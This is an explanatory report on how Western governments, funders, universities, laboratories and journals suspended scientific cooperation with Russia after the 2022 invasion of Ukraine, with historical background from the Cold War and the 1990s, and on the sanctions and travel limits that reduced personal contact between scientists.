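# How Western Scientific Ties with Russia Were Cut After the 2022 Invasion of Ukraine, and What This Suggests for US–China AI Contact

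## Scientific ties between Russia and the West before 2022

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments, research funders, universities and laboratories suspended or ended most of their official scientific cooperation with Russian institutions. These measures are called scientific sanctions. Some are legally binding, and others are decisions made by individual funders, universities or laboratories. Some cooperation survived, including the International Space Station, the ITER fusion project in southern France and much of the co-authorship between individual scientists. The episode is one of the few recent cases that bear on what would happen to contact between American and Chinese AI researchers and officials in a war or a severe crisis.

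A political crisis does not affect all scientific ties between two countries equally. Institutional ties rest on an agreement, contract or grant between organisations or governments. Governments sign agreements that name fields of cooperation and ease visas and payments. Funding programmes, such as the European Union's Horizon 2020 and its successor Horizon Europe, pay for joint projects. States join organisations such as ITER and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, usually under a treaty. Universities and laboratories also sign contracts with each other. Individual ties do not depend on such arrangements. For example, two mathematicians in Boston and Novosibirsk can write an article together by email without any agreement between their employers.

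In very large experiments, the co-authorship recorded in databases is partly an institutional tie. A physicist in Moscow, for example, is listed as an author on a CERN detector's papers because the physicist's institute belongs to the collaboration.

### From academy visits to joint laboratories

In the early Cold War, a single consultation between an American and a Soviet scientist took months to arrange. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) describes how an American who had found a suitable Soviet colleague, often by reading journals in a library, needed the consent of the university, the State Department, the colleague's employer and the Soviet authorities. A cultural exchange agreement between the two governments in January 1958 made contact easier by allowing for a programme that the two national academies of sciences ran from 1959. The programme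 grew from 20 visits a year to hundreds. By the mid-1970s it amounted to 167 person-months a year in each direction, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). In the same decade Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, made science a prominent part of détente, and the two governments signed 11 agreements on science and technology.

In 1967 CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on particle physics work at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where a 70 GeV accelerator was about to become the most powerful in the world. CERN supplied equipment and expertise, and its physicists ran joint experiments there. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025) describes how CERN managers and Swiss officials sorted the equipment by country of origin and asked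 each government for export permission. The European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, and the Serpukhov staff had to find a substitute. The United States did not sign its own accelerator agreement with the Soviet Union until 1970. American negotiators had to satisfy tighter security rules and insisted on strict reciprocity, down to seven scientists from each side.

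CERN's second Soviet partner was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow. The socialist countries set up JINR as an intergovernmental organisation in 1956, and Russia now provides most of its funding. The two laboratories exchanged staff from 1959. After the Soviet Union broke up, CERN signed new agreements with JINR in 1992 and with Russia in 1993.

### Rescue money and emigration in the 1990s

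After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian science came to depend on money from its former Western rivals. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that Russian spending on civilian science fell from 1.03% of national product in 1991 to 0.54% in 1992 and 0.32% in 1999, while national product was itself shrinking. *Soros Fund Launches 'Noah's Ark' with $100 Million for Science in FSU* (Physics Today, 1993) reports that a senior physicist earned about $12 a month at the exchange rate of late 1992, and that the financier George Soros had decided to give $100 million over two years to scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation paid researchers directly, after peer review, to bypass the old institutes and academies. Western European governments set up a parallel fund.

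A former director of the Russian Foundation for Basic Research estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of Russian basic science in 1995. Individual institutes also relied on foreign money. The Ioffe Institute, a leading physics centre in St Petersburg, got 30% of its income that year from international programmes, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). It spent 65% of its budget on salaries and only 5–7% on research and equipment, whose share had been 40–50% in 1991.

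Shiltsev (2025), in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*, estimates that 15,000–20,000 researchers emigrated permanently in the 1990s and 2000s, of whom 2,000–3,000 worked in particle and nuclear physics, astrophysics and related technologies. There was no reliable count. For 1993–1996 alone, Dezhina and Graham found estimates ranging from about 7,000, including people on long contracts abroad, to as many as 40,000. The emigrants kept in touch with former colleagues. They supervised students jointly with them, arranged access to equipment and brought Russian groups into Western projects, which created many individual ties alongside the official ones.

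Russia and the West also formed new institutional ties. In 1996 Russia, the United States, Canada and the five Nordic countries founded the Arctic Council, whose expert working groups carry out environmental and scientific projects. Assembly of the International Space Station began in 1998, with Russia as a core partner. In October 2011 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to help found a graduate university outside Moscow, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech). The MIT News announcement, *Skolkovo Foundation and MIT to collaborate on developing the Skolkovo Institute*, describes a three-year agreement to build a university with 1,200 students and 200 faculty, working on energy, biomedicine, information technology, space and nuclear science. Edward Crawley, an MIT engineering professor, became Skoltech's first president.

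Skoltech was a project of Dmitry Medvedev, who as president hoped to give Russia its own Silicon Valley. Reiter (2022) reports in *There's plenty of idiots on both sides of the Atlantic* that the contract required the Skolkovo Foundation to pay MIT $302.5 million over three years. The foundation's academic advisers objected twice and called the partnership a waste of money. Former staff still disagree about how much MIT contributed. One told Reiter that the Americans had merely lent their logo, while Victor Lempitsky, who led Skoltech's computer vision group, remembered people at MIT who joined in the research and helped write courses.

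### The partial boycott of 1980

Crises had threatened cooperation before. The CERN agreement was a year old when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The invasion raised doubts about continuing the collaboration, but the work at Serpukhov went on, and both sides completed their first joint experiments by the end of the year.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and, a month later, exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. After the invasion, the State Department deferred all high-level bilateral exchanges but allowed some working-level ones to continue. In March 1980, Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community* reported that exchanges, once steady, had sharply declined. The Stanford accelerator laboratory postponed a joint conference, and the US government withheld a $10 million component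 that American engineers had built for a Russian power-generation experiment.

The National Academy of Sciences acted separately, over Sakharov. Its council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), and later extended the suspension until 1985. The academy left individual scientists to decide by their own consciences whether to visit, and it continued its exchange programme for individuals. The council also exempted talks on arms control, which it thought too important to stop. The first exploratory meeting took place in June 1981, during the suspension, and regular closed sessions began in January 1982. By 2004 the two academies had held 30 of them.

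Many scientists went further than their academy. Berkeley Lab's *Morris (Moishe) Pripstein* records that physicists in Berkeley had organised a voluntary moratorium on exchanges with the Soviet Union, which began with 500 signatories and reached about 8,000 in 44 countries after Sakharov's exile. Others refused to join. The theorist Kip Thorne continued a ten-year-old project on gravitational waves with a group at Moscow State University, and told Physics Today that contact between individual scientists was the strongest and "least noisy" channel between the two countries. When the climate scientist John Imbrie asked colleagues whether to attend a symposium in Siberia that summer, opinion was split, and four of them went.

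The evidence on whether the damage lasted is mixed. Doel reports that many American participants remember the 1980s as the golden age of joint work with the Soviets, and credits the mechanisms and trust that both sides had built over the previous twenty years. These participants had stayed in the programmes, so their recollections probably make the decade look better than it was. Academy exchanges fell to 50 person-months a year in the early 1980s, although the National Research Council attributes this to budget cuts at the agency that funded them. For some time there was little political result. Sakharov was still in exile in 1985, when the academy's leaders concluded that their channels to Moscow had become too weak to influence human rights cases. They restored the full programme that year.

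### Crimea and after, 2014–2021

Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 drew a narrower response, and the United States made most of the cuts. On 2 April NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government. CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014) reported that the order appeared to stem from a wider State Department directive, and that the space station accounted for most of NASA's dealings with Russia. The Department of Energy barred Russian citizens from its laboratories, except those already in the country or on their way, and cancelled visits to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory under an accord only months old. Chemistry World's *US bans Russian scientists visiting energy labs and Nasa* reported that more than 2,000 Russian scientists had worked with the department's laboratories under contract in 2012. Physics World's *US–Russia tensions hit scientists*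 reported that August that work on nuclear security continued, as did an MIT programme that sent students to Russia.

Elsewhere, cooperation mostly continued. Canada, which then chaired the Arctic Council, proposed suspending its work, but the other members thought this unnecessary. *Is It Possible to Continue Cooperating with Russia in the Arctic Council?*, by the Finnish Arctic scholar Timo Koivurova in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that meetings of Arctic defence chiefs with Russia ended, while the eight Council members concluded a binding agreement on scientific cooperation in 2017. CERN and Russia signed a new five-year agreement in April 2019. The FBI's Boston office warned publicly in 2014 that the Skolkovo Foundation might give the Russian government access to sensitive American research. MIT still renewed its Skoltech contract more than once, most recently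 in December 2019 for five years, and withdrew only after the 2022 invasion.

Co-authorship between Ukrainians and Russians is the hardest test of individual ties in this period, because their countries were fighting each other. Nazarovets (2017), in *War and Peace*, found 7,840 articles and conference papers in the Scopus database from 2007 to 2016 with at least one author at an institution in each country. Of these, 3,631 had authors from Ukraine and Russia only. The number of papers that also had authors from other countries did not change significantly after 2014, while the number of purely Ukrainian–Russian papers fell slightly in 2016.

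Nazarovets's conclusions are rightly cautious. Papers from 2014 and 2015 largely report work finished before the fighting, so only 2016 is informative. Some of that year's dip may be due to Ukraine's loss of laboratories in Crimea and the Donbas rather than a refusal to cooperate. The steady number of multinational papers is also limited evidence of goodwill. The leading third countries (the United States, France, Poland, Italy and Britain) each appear on between 1,500 and 1,900 of the papers, and such similar totals suggest that many are the same papers, from large physics collaborations that list every member institute. A Ukrainian physicist in such a collaboration could avoid Russian co-authors only by leaving the experiment. The study shows that two years of limited war had not broken these ties, but it cannot show what a full-scale invasion would do.

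### What Russia's partners stood to lose

During the Cold War, American scientists valued Soviet colleagues most for their theoretical work. A 1985 White House assessment rated the Soviet Union comparable to the United States in mathematics and several branches of theoretical physics, and weaker in molecular biology and computer science. By 2022 this was a much weaker reason to collaborate, because many of the best theorists had emigrated. Doel points out that global research networks had also made scientists less dependent on local partners for data. The Russian contributions that were still hard to replace were mostly physical.

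Western scientists worked with Russia first of all because of geography. About half of the Arctic is Russian, so measurements of thawing permafrost, wildlife or coastal waters that stop at the Russian border leave out half of the region. Around the time of the invasion, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) found a few dozen active projects in the National Science Foundation's grant database that referred to Russia, most of them in Arctic research.

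The United States and Russia depended on each other in human spaceflight. After NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only in Russian Soyuz capsules, at about $70 million a seat, and Russia relied on the income. In 2014 the space policy scholar John Logsdon told the Associated Press that it would have been "the end" of the station if NASA had cut off access to it. SpaceX ended American dependence on Soyuz when it began flying crews in 2020, but the partners still ran the station jointly.

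Particle physics relied on Russian hardware and the people who understood it. JINR helped build CERN's Large Hadron Collider and three of its detectors, ALICE, ATLAS and CMS (CERN Courier, *CERN and JINR sign new agreement*, 2010). Russia was also a founding member of ITER and a major partner in two research facilities in Germany, the European X-ray laser and the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research (Ambrose, *Ukraine Invasion Triggers Push to Cut Science Ties With Russia*, 2022).

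When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, more than 1,100 scientists from Russian institutes were taking part in CERN's experiments, and Russia held the rotating chair of the Arctic Council. MIT was in the third year of its latest contract with Skoltech. An American astronaut on the International Space Station was due to return to Earth the following month in a Russian Soyuz capsule.

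## How governments, funders and universities suspended partnerships

The first scientific sanctions came the day after the invasion began, and the United States government announced its own fifteen weeks later. The timing depended largely on how many people had to agree. A German ministry could halt programmes it paid for, and a university president could end a contract, but US officials spent months consulting across a research system that no single ministry runs.

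### Germany and MIT, 25 February

On 25 February 2022, Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) halted cooperation with Russia in science, research and vocational training. It froze all current and planned activities and ruled out new ones until further notice. It applied the same terms to Belarus, which had let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory. In its announcement, the ministry acknowledged that cooperation with Russia served both countries and helped with problems such as climate change (BMBF, 2022).

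The same day, ten of Germany's main research bodies, including the Max Planck Society, the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), issued a joint statement as the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany. *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* (2022) recommended that cooperation with Russian state institutions and companies be frozen immediately, that German research money no longer benefit Russia, and that no joint scientific events take place. Each organisation formally still had to decide for itself, but the government left them little choice. *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus* (2022), a notice from the Swedish university KTH, mentions a ministry directive to all German research institutes to suspend cooperation.

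Universities stopped joint research projects, degree programmes and exchanges of students and staff. The HRK's database listed 970 partnerships between 214 German universities and 279 Russian institutions, according to its *Consequences for German-Russian Higher Education Cooperation*. The DFG, which funds individual research projects, stopped accepting German–Russian proposals and froze those it had already received. It also suspended collaboration within ongoing projects but kept paying the German researchers and let them adapt their plans, according to *Information on DFG measures for cooperations with Russia*, a notice from the Czech Science Foundation (GACR) to its own applicants.

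The freeze shut down a working instrument, the German X-ray telescope eROSITA, which had launched in 2019 aboard a Russian satellite to survey the sky for black holes. The Max Planck institute that built and operated the telescope put it into safe mode on 26 February, according to Space.com's *Germany switches off black hole telescope on Russian satellite, halts space cooperation*. The German Aerospace Center, which had funded the mission jointly with the Russian space agency, announced on 3 March that it was ending bilateral cooperation with Russia (DLR, 2022).

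MIT also acted on 25 February. Its president, Rafael Reif, consulted senior colleagues and decided to end the university's relationship with Skoltech. MIT gave notice that day under a termination right in the contract, so it needed nobody else's consent (MIT, 2022). In a short statement, the university called this a rejection of the Russian government's actions in Ukraine, and expressed deep regret and respect for its Russian colleagues.

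By then the partnership had shrunk. Science|Business reported that about 24 MIT instructors had taught at Skoltech in 2014–15 and that MIT had adapted 33 of its courses for use there, but that MIT began to scale back soon after the FBI's 2014 warning. Skoltech still depended on the Russian state, which together with the Skolkovo Foundation supplied 85% of its income of 8.2 billion rubles in 2020. Nine joint research projects, each planned for three years, had been running since mid-2020. Skoltech told the Russian news agency Interfax that each side would decide whether to keep supporting them after preliminary reports due that month (*MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation*, 2022). In its public reply, *Statement concerning annulment of cooperation with MIT* (2022), Skoltech expressed regret and credited MIT with a significant part in its development.

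### The European Union, March and April

Other European countries followed within a week. On 1 March the Danish research minister asked universities to suspend research ties with Russia and Belarus. On 2 March Poland's rectors and its Academy of Sciences called for an end to cooperation with Russian government organisations, Science|Business reported. The European University Association, which had 16 Russian members, cut contact with Russian central government agencies but advised universities to review existing projects case by case. Killeen's *Europe Cuts Ties With Russian Researchers, EU Suspends Funding* reports that Dutch research bodies announced a freeze on 4 March at their government's request. Belgium's rectors instead asked governments to let academic cooperation continue as far as possible.

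The European Commission manages the EU's research programmes, so it could act through its own contracts. Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for research, announced a suspension on 2 March, and the Commission published the details two days later in *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022). It would sign no new contracts with Russian organisations under Horizon Europe and would stop paying them under existing ones. It also began reviewing every running project with a Russian participant.

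Horizon Europe, which had started the year before, had no running projects with Russian participants. Four grants involving four Russian organisations were in preparation, and the Commission suspended all four grants. Gabriel had initially counted five organisations. The older programme, Horizon 2020, still had 86 active projects with 78 Russian organisations. Twenty-nine of those organisations, in 18 projects, had been awarded a total of €12.6 million.

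That was a very small part of a programme of nearly €80 billion, and averaged about €430,000 for each of the 29 organisations. The other 49 apparently took part without EU money, so stopping payments alone would not have affected them.

The Commission went further on 8 April, after Ukraine found evidence of mass killings in towns near Kyiv that Russian troops had occupied. Gabriel ordered an end to the grant agreements with Russian public bodies, as Science|Business reported in *EU commissioner announces new research sanctions for Russia* (2022). The EU's fifth package of economic sanctions, adopted the same day, gave the decision a legal basis by prohibiting direct or indirect support, under any EU or national programme, to any body in Russia with more than 50% public ownership or control.

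*Informal COMPET Prague Lunch Debate*, a background paper written for EU research ministers later that year, reports that the Commission ended 117 Russian participations in Horizon 2020 projects as a result. The number of organisations was smaller because one institute could belong to several projects. The 117 probably include many participants that had received no EU money, in which case the April decision removed partners whom the payment stop had left in place. Research Professional News' *EU funding freeze for Russian public bodies* reported that the decision put joint projects and their data sources in doubt.

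The Commission also changed the rules of Horizon Europe to exclude every organisation, public or private, based in Russia, Belarus or the occupied parts of Ukraine. It could make exceptions case by case, such as for humanitarian aid or contacts between people. Individual Russians who passed a check against the sanctions list were still eligible for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and for grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. Russian students could still come to European universities under the Erasmus+ exchange programme.

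### Britain, March

The main British funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), paused payments in early March without waiting for ministers. The pause covered almost 50 grants with partners in Russia, together worth tens of millions of pounds, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI suspends funding for Russia-linked projects* (2022). One was a £656,752 grant to Adrian Muxworthy of Imperial College London, who was studying magnetic fields in ancient rocks with a colleague at the Russian Academy of Sciences. Muxworthy told Research Professional News that the pause was annoying but unimportant compared with events in Ukraine (*Funding agency freezes money for UK researchers collaborating with colleagues in Russia*). The pause in effect stopped the British half of such projects too, whereas the DFG had deliberately kept the German half of its projects going.

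On 27 March the UK science minister, George Freeman, made the pause government policy. In *Research and innovation sanctions on Russia and support for Ukraine* (2022), he confirmed that payments to projects "with a Russian dimension" would stay frozen while officials worked out which benefited the Russian regime. Public funders would support no new joint projects, and Britain suspended its official science dialogue with Moscow. The government said it would permanently end existing projects only if they directly benefited the regime.

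These rules covered public research money. The government offered only advice on partnerships that universities paid for themselves. Freeman and Donelan, the minister for universities, wrote to universities the same day, asking them to review their Russian partnerships and investments and to "take appropriate action" through their own governing bodies (Freeman and Donelan, 2022).

### The American guidance of 11 June

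By the end of March most European governments had a policy but the United States did not, although American researchers were Russia's most frequent partners. UNESCO counted 14,476 papers with both Russian and American authors from 2017 to 2019. Science|Business attributed the delay to several causes. Officials apparently feared that a flat order would cause confusion or protest in American universities, and thought some open scientific channels might help diplomatically. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was also in turmoil because its director had resigned over complaints of bullying shortly before the war. Meanwhile, most universities settled the question with their own faculty.

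The policy came on 11 June, just before a meeting of science ministers from the G7 group of large democracies. The White House said it would "wind down" research ties with institutions affiliated with the Russian government, on these terms:

1. Projects that had begun or received funding before the invasion could run to completion.
2. Agencies would start no new projects in "affected subject areas", a term the policy left undefined.
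3. Agencies were to limit their dealings with the heads of state-affiliated Russian universities and institutes, and with anyone who had publicly supported the invasion.
4. National laboratories and similar bodies that work for the government should ask the agency that sponsors them what to do.
5. Non-government institutions, including most universities, should decide for themselves.
6. The United States would limit its engagement with the Russian government in international projects until the war ended, except where international law required otherwise.

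The third point excluded a good part of Russia's academic leadership, because dozens of university rectors had signed a statement supporting the war soon after it began. The fourth applied to large laboratories such as Argonne, which the University of Chicago manages for the Department of Energy, and Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Pentagon. MIT could therefore set its own policy on campus but had to follow the government's at Lincoln.

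White House officials cited the ITER fusion project as an example of the exception for international law, saying that the treaty behind it has no provision for expelling a member (Ambrose, 2022, *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia*).

Officials said less about what would stop. The National Science Foundation said it was unlikely to make new awards involving Russian collaboration. It rarely paid Russian institutions directly, though American universities passed on money from a handful of its grants to Russian partners, often to hire field technicians. The Department of Energy's science office declined to comment. In the year before the pandemic, 220 Russian scientists had used its X-ray sources and other shared facilities, and in June 2022 it was still unclear whether they could return.

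The American rule was less strict than the German and European ones, at least on paper, because it let existing projects finish. It also came late enough to spare officials some hard choices, since anyone who had been planning a new project with a Russian state institute in March had probably given it up by June.

### Where the line between institutions and individuals failed

Nearly all of these governments said their measures were aimed at the Russian state, not at Russian scientists. Freeman did not want to punish "individual innocent Russian scientists or innovators with benign research interests". The G7 science ministers promised in June to continue exchanges with Russian scientists and students as far as possible. The distinction is appealing because many Russian researchers had protested against the war at some risk to themselves.

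Russian research institutions are usually part of the state. For 2022, a Russian ministry counted 896 public universities out of 1,208, and the ministry of science also controls the hundreds of research institutes that once belonged to the Academy of Sciences. A ban on bodies with more than 50% public ownership therefore covers most places where a Russian scientist can work. The American policy also explicitly included individuals who "continue to be employed by" the institutions it covered. Read literally, it left American agencies free to work with few Russian scientists other than those who had quit or emigrated.

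The European exemptions also helped scientists who were willing to leave Russia much more than those who stayed. A physicist in Novosibirsk could apply for a European fellowship, but their institute could not join a European project.

DESY, a German national laboratory for X-ray science and particle physics, applied the strictest rules. The directorate's *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (DESY, 2022), dated 15 March, suspended all existing cooperation with Russian and Belarusian institutions. It also barred their staff, "regardless of nationality", from visiting, sitting on committees, and using DESY's computers or the data on them. The ban depended on a person's employer, so it did not cover a Russian employed by a German university.

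DESY then extended the ban to papers and conferences, which the American policy did not mention. It suspended all publications with participants from Russian institutions, including those that were finished but not yet in print. It withdrew invitations to speakers from Russian institutes and barred its employees from taking part, even online, in any conference that had announced such a speaker. DESY stated elsewhere that it would maintain contacts with individual Russian scientists case by case (DESY). Those contacts seem unlikely to have led to much, since the two sides could not publish together, share data on the laboratory's computers or speak at the same meeting.

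Peter-André Alt, president of the rectors' conference, read the German freeze less strictly than DESY did. He urged German researchers to keep exchanging information with Russian colleagues, many of whom opposed their government. According to Science|Business, he held that the suspension of formal projects still allowed academics to talk to Russians and even to do research with them privately. A mathematician at a German university and a physicist at DESY could thus face opposite rules on writing a paper with a friend in Moscow, even though both were subject to the same ministry's policy.

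Joint papers caused trouble outside Germany too, because papers normally list each author's employer. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023), written by opponents of the sanctions, gives the most detailed account. Its contributors include physicists who lived through the disputes, so it is good evidence of what happened in particular experiments, but not of how common such cases were.

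One contributor, the theorist John Ellis, reports that some European countries forbade their scientists to sign papers with colleagues from Russian institutes. In an experiment with hundreds of authors, such a rule can delay everyone's results. The Belle II experiment in Japan, which has both Russian and Ukrainian members, solved the problem by removing all institutes from its author lists and giving only each author's name and ORCID number, a personal identifier that researchers keep when they change jobs. The experiments at CERN took about a year to agree on a different solution.

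From July 2022 the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) similarly let physicists who did not actively support the war register for conferences with the union itself as their affiliation. According to Dmitry Kazakov, a physicist at Dubna, the Russian authorities that pay for such trips do not accept this affiliation, so Russian physicists who relied on that funding could not meet both the organisers' and the funder's requirements.

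The evidence is thinner outside physics. The historian Sonja Brentjes writes in the same collection that German institutions also told scholars not to publish with colleagues at Russian institutes, and that some humanities projects had to do without Russian archives and collections. Brentjes adds that nobody knows how many people this affected.

### Journals refuse to boycott authors

Ukrainian scientists also asked journals worldwide to reject manuscripts from Russia, but few agreed. Editors cited the principle that journals should not discriminate by nationality or political opinion, and noted that their predecessors had accepted Soviet papers throughout the Cold War, according to a report of 10 March reproduced by Library Learning Space (2022). *How scientific publishers reacted to the Russo-Ukrainian war*, a survey by the German science library TIB, likewise found that most publishers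 did not act on the appeal and relied on the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for editors. Some publishers showed support in other ways, such as giving Ukrainian researchers free access to their journals.

The *Journal of Molecular Structure*, a chemistry journal owned by Elsevier, was an exception. Gaind (2022) reported on 1 March that its editors would no longer consider papers by scientists at Russian institutions. One editor, writing to a reviewer, defended this as a ban on institutions "and not a judgment on scientists", the same distinction that governments were making. The distinction made no practical difference to scientists whose papers were rejected. On 21 March Elsevier overruled the editors, saying that such restrictions harm individual researchers, whatever their politics, and their co-authors in other countries. The American campus news site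 The College Fix published extracts from both letters.

Journals could keep to their principle more easily than laboratories could. A publisher that accepts a paper from Moscow has no contract with the author's institute and usually pays it nothing, so the cuts in research funding did not apply. Kazakov reports that international journals still accept papers from Russian institutes, but that many of these papers end up behind paywalls because the authors cannot transfer the open-access fee.

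### What still stands in late 2026

The EU's restrictions have the firmest legal basis, and they remain in place. The ban on supporting Russian public bodies is in the EU's main sanctions regulation, 833/2014. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026) amended that regulation again in April 2026, and in July governments had the text of a further amendment to consider (Council of the European Union, 2026). In September, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) still described nuclear fusion as an exception to the general break.

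It is harder to tell whether the other measures still apply. Germany's ministry, universities and laboratories all suspended cooperation "until further notice", and DESY still had its rules on its website under those words in May 2026. The American guidance was an executive policy, not a law. Its text is now in the online archive of the Biden White House, but that doesn't show whether the Trump administration still applies it. The British announcement also dates from an earlier government.

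Peace talks have not yet changed any of these measures. On 6 December 2026 Politico reported that Ukraine's European allies had agreed on a framework for negotiations. It would lift sanctions gradually if Russia signs and keeps a peace agreement, and restore them immediately if Russia breaks it. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe agrees on framework to ease sanctions on Russia* (2026), officials in Brussels were still drafting the mechanism, and the Commission had said three days earlier that the next round of talks had no date. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss lifting sanctions on Russia* (2026) adds that European governments will consider relief only once the fighting stops. Neither outlet mentions any provision for research.

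Even lifting all sanctions would not restore the projects and contracts that funders and universities cancelled. The 117 participations were in projects under Horizon 2020, which stopped awarding grants years ago, and its successor, Horizon Europe, ends in 2027. MIT's last contract with Skoltech would have expired around the end of 2024 anyway. Russian institutes would have to negotiate new agreements with partners who have since reorganised their work without them.

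## How sanctions, travel limits and Russian prosecutions reduced personal contact

Scientists' contact with colleagues in Russia shrank even in fields far removed from weapons, although most Western governments still let them write to each other, meet at conferences and publish together. Andrei Gudkov, a Moscow-born oncologist in New York state, had run joint projects with Russian cancer centres for three decades. By late 2023 some of his former colleagues would not speak to him on the phone, and he called Russia less often to avoid putting them at risk, according to Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023).

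Western governments and companies made it harder for Russian scientists to travel, make payments and buy equipment, while the Russian authorities made it riskier for them to have foreign contacts. Much of the evidence on both comes from T-invariant, a news site run by Russian academics in exile. It has good sources inside Russian institutes, but most of them are anonymous, and the site is openly critical of the Russian government.

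### What the sanctions lists forbid

*Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (2026), by Orlova, the head of T-invariant, counts 55 Russian research and educational organisations on at least one Western sanctions list in April 2026. Eleven university rectors were also under personal sanctions.

An export-control list restricts what suppliers may sell to an institution, including software and technical knowledge. A financial sanctions list freezes the institution's assets and bars people in the issuing country from doing business with it. The US Treasury put Skoltech under financial sanctions in August 2022, and the Treasury's public database, *Sanctions List Search*, still listed it in September 2026. In 2022, Skoltech received 22 notices from Western partners ending contracts.

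In July 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 130 organisations in Russia, China and Iran with which it will not fund joint basic research. Govorit Moskva's *Пентагон внёс 33 российских вуза в список угроз нацбезопасности США* reports that the list includes 33 Russian universities, among them Moscow State University, and Russian research centres, including several institutes of the Academy of Sciences. The exclusion extends to the organisations' employees, according to Radio Svoboda's *Пентагон включив провідні російські виші до списку закладів, які загрожують безпеці США*. An American physicist who hopes for a Pentagon grant therefore has a reason not to write a paper with a friend at Moscow State University, even if no law forbids it.

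At least some sanctions lists do not prohibit publishing with a listed institution's authors. The British entry for the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), which OpenSanctions reproduces, imposes an asset freeze and restricts trust services but does not mention papers. Orlova writes that a listing also prohibits joint publication, and many people treat it that way.

The name of a listed institution could also embarrass people who had worked or studied there. Physics Today's *In Ukraine, science will need rebuilding postwar* describes a doctoral student, Semenyakin, who left Skoltech a few months before finishing and moved to Leiden. Semenyakin wanted to thank the Russian adviser but preferred not to have Skoltech on the thesis.

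### Equipment, payments, travel and databases

Long before 2022, suppliers were treating export rules as stricter than they were. When the EU restricted exports to Russia's defence industry in July 2014, it still allowed sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to civilian users. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that many Western companies refused orders from Russian laboratories anyway. Shilov, one of the scientists they turned down, acknowledged that a company selling a piece of glass cannot tell whether it will end up in a military laser or a medical one.

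After the invasion, restrictions on technology, software, shipping and banking left Russian laboratories short of reagents and seeds. More than 18 months later, a senior research manager at a sanctioned university told Science|Business that it was "impossible to buy anything". Such shortages reduce contact indirectly, because a laboratory that cannot run experiments has less to offer foreign partners.

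Travel became slow and expensive. Direct flights between Russia and the EU or the United States ended, so Russian scientists had to change planes in places such as Turkey, Serbia or the United Arab Emirates, which made tickets cost two to three times as much. Russian credit cards stopped working in Europe. Some researchers used bank cards from Kazakhstan instead, according to The Moscow Times.

Visas also became harder to get, and not only for Europe. Within weeks of the invasion the White House launched a campaign to attract Russian scientists, but DW's *Reports* (2024) described Russian physicists whom the United States had refused entry. Some hosts withdrew invitations before visas became an issue. A few days before the invasion, an Arctic researcher who gave her name as Anastasiya learned she had won a place on a funded six-month project in Britain. The organisers cancelled it within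 days, and in early March a summer school on Svalbard also withdrew her place.

Russian institutions also lost their subscriptions. Clarivate, which owns the citation database Web of Science, stopped doing business in Russia in March 2022 and disconnected Russian organisations in May. Elsevier cut off access to its rival database, Scopus. About 15 large publishers suspended sales to research organisations in Russia and Belarus.

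Russian officials put the loss of access at 97.5%, but sources differ on what the figure covers. Orlova attributes it to the Russian Academy of Sciences and applies it to the world's subscription-based scientific literature. The Moscow Times attributes it to the science ministry and applies it to all work-related information, including professional social networks and cloud storage. The figure probably overstates how much Russians could no longer read, since some download what they need while abroad.

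### Why employers avoid Russian experimentalists

Scientists who left Russia still faced these obstacles. Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so a university that hires or trains a foreign physicist may need to check whether it is passing on restricted technology. The University of Ulm, for example, asks its departments for the CV of anyone who has not lived exclusively in the EU for the past five years. In T-invariant's *By the Color of Their Passport*, a German researcher who knows the procedure says that people with Russian, Chinese or Iranian passports get a closer look, and that any tie to a sanctioned institution is then decisive, even if they only studied at one, such as MIPT.

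In October 2025 the University of Bonn applied such controls to students. It barred 65 Russians, along with students from Iran and China, from certain master's courses in computer science and cybersecurity, and said the federal government required this. The students could still attend lectures and read the teaching materials, but could not earn credits. Dmitry Dubrovsky, a Russian historian and sociologist at Charles University in Prague, calls this over-compliance, arguing that much of the material is public and most of the students do not plan to return to Russia. His objection is stronger for lectures than for the supervised laboratory courses, where students learn things that are not in the teaching materials.

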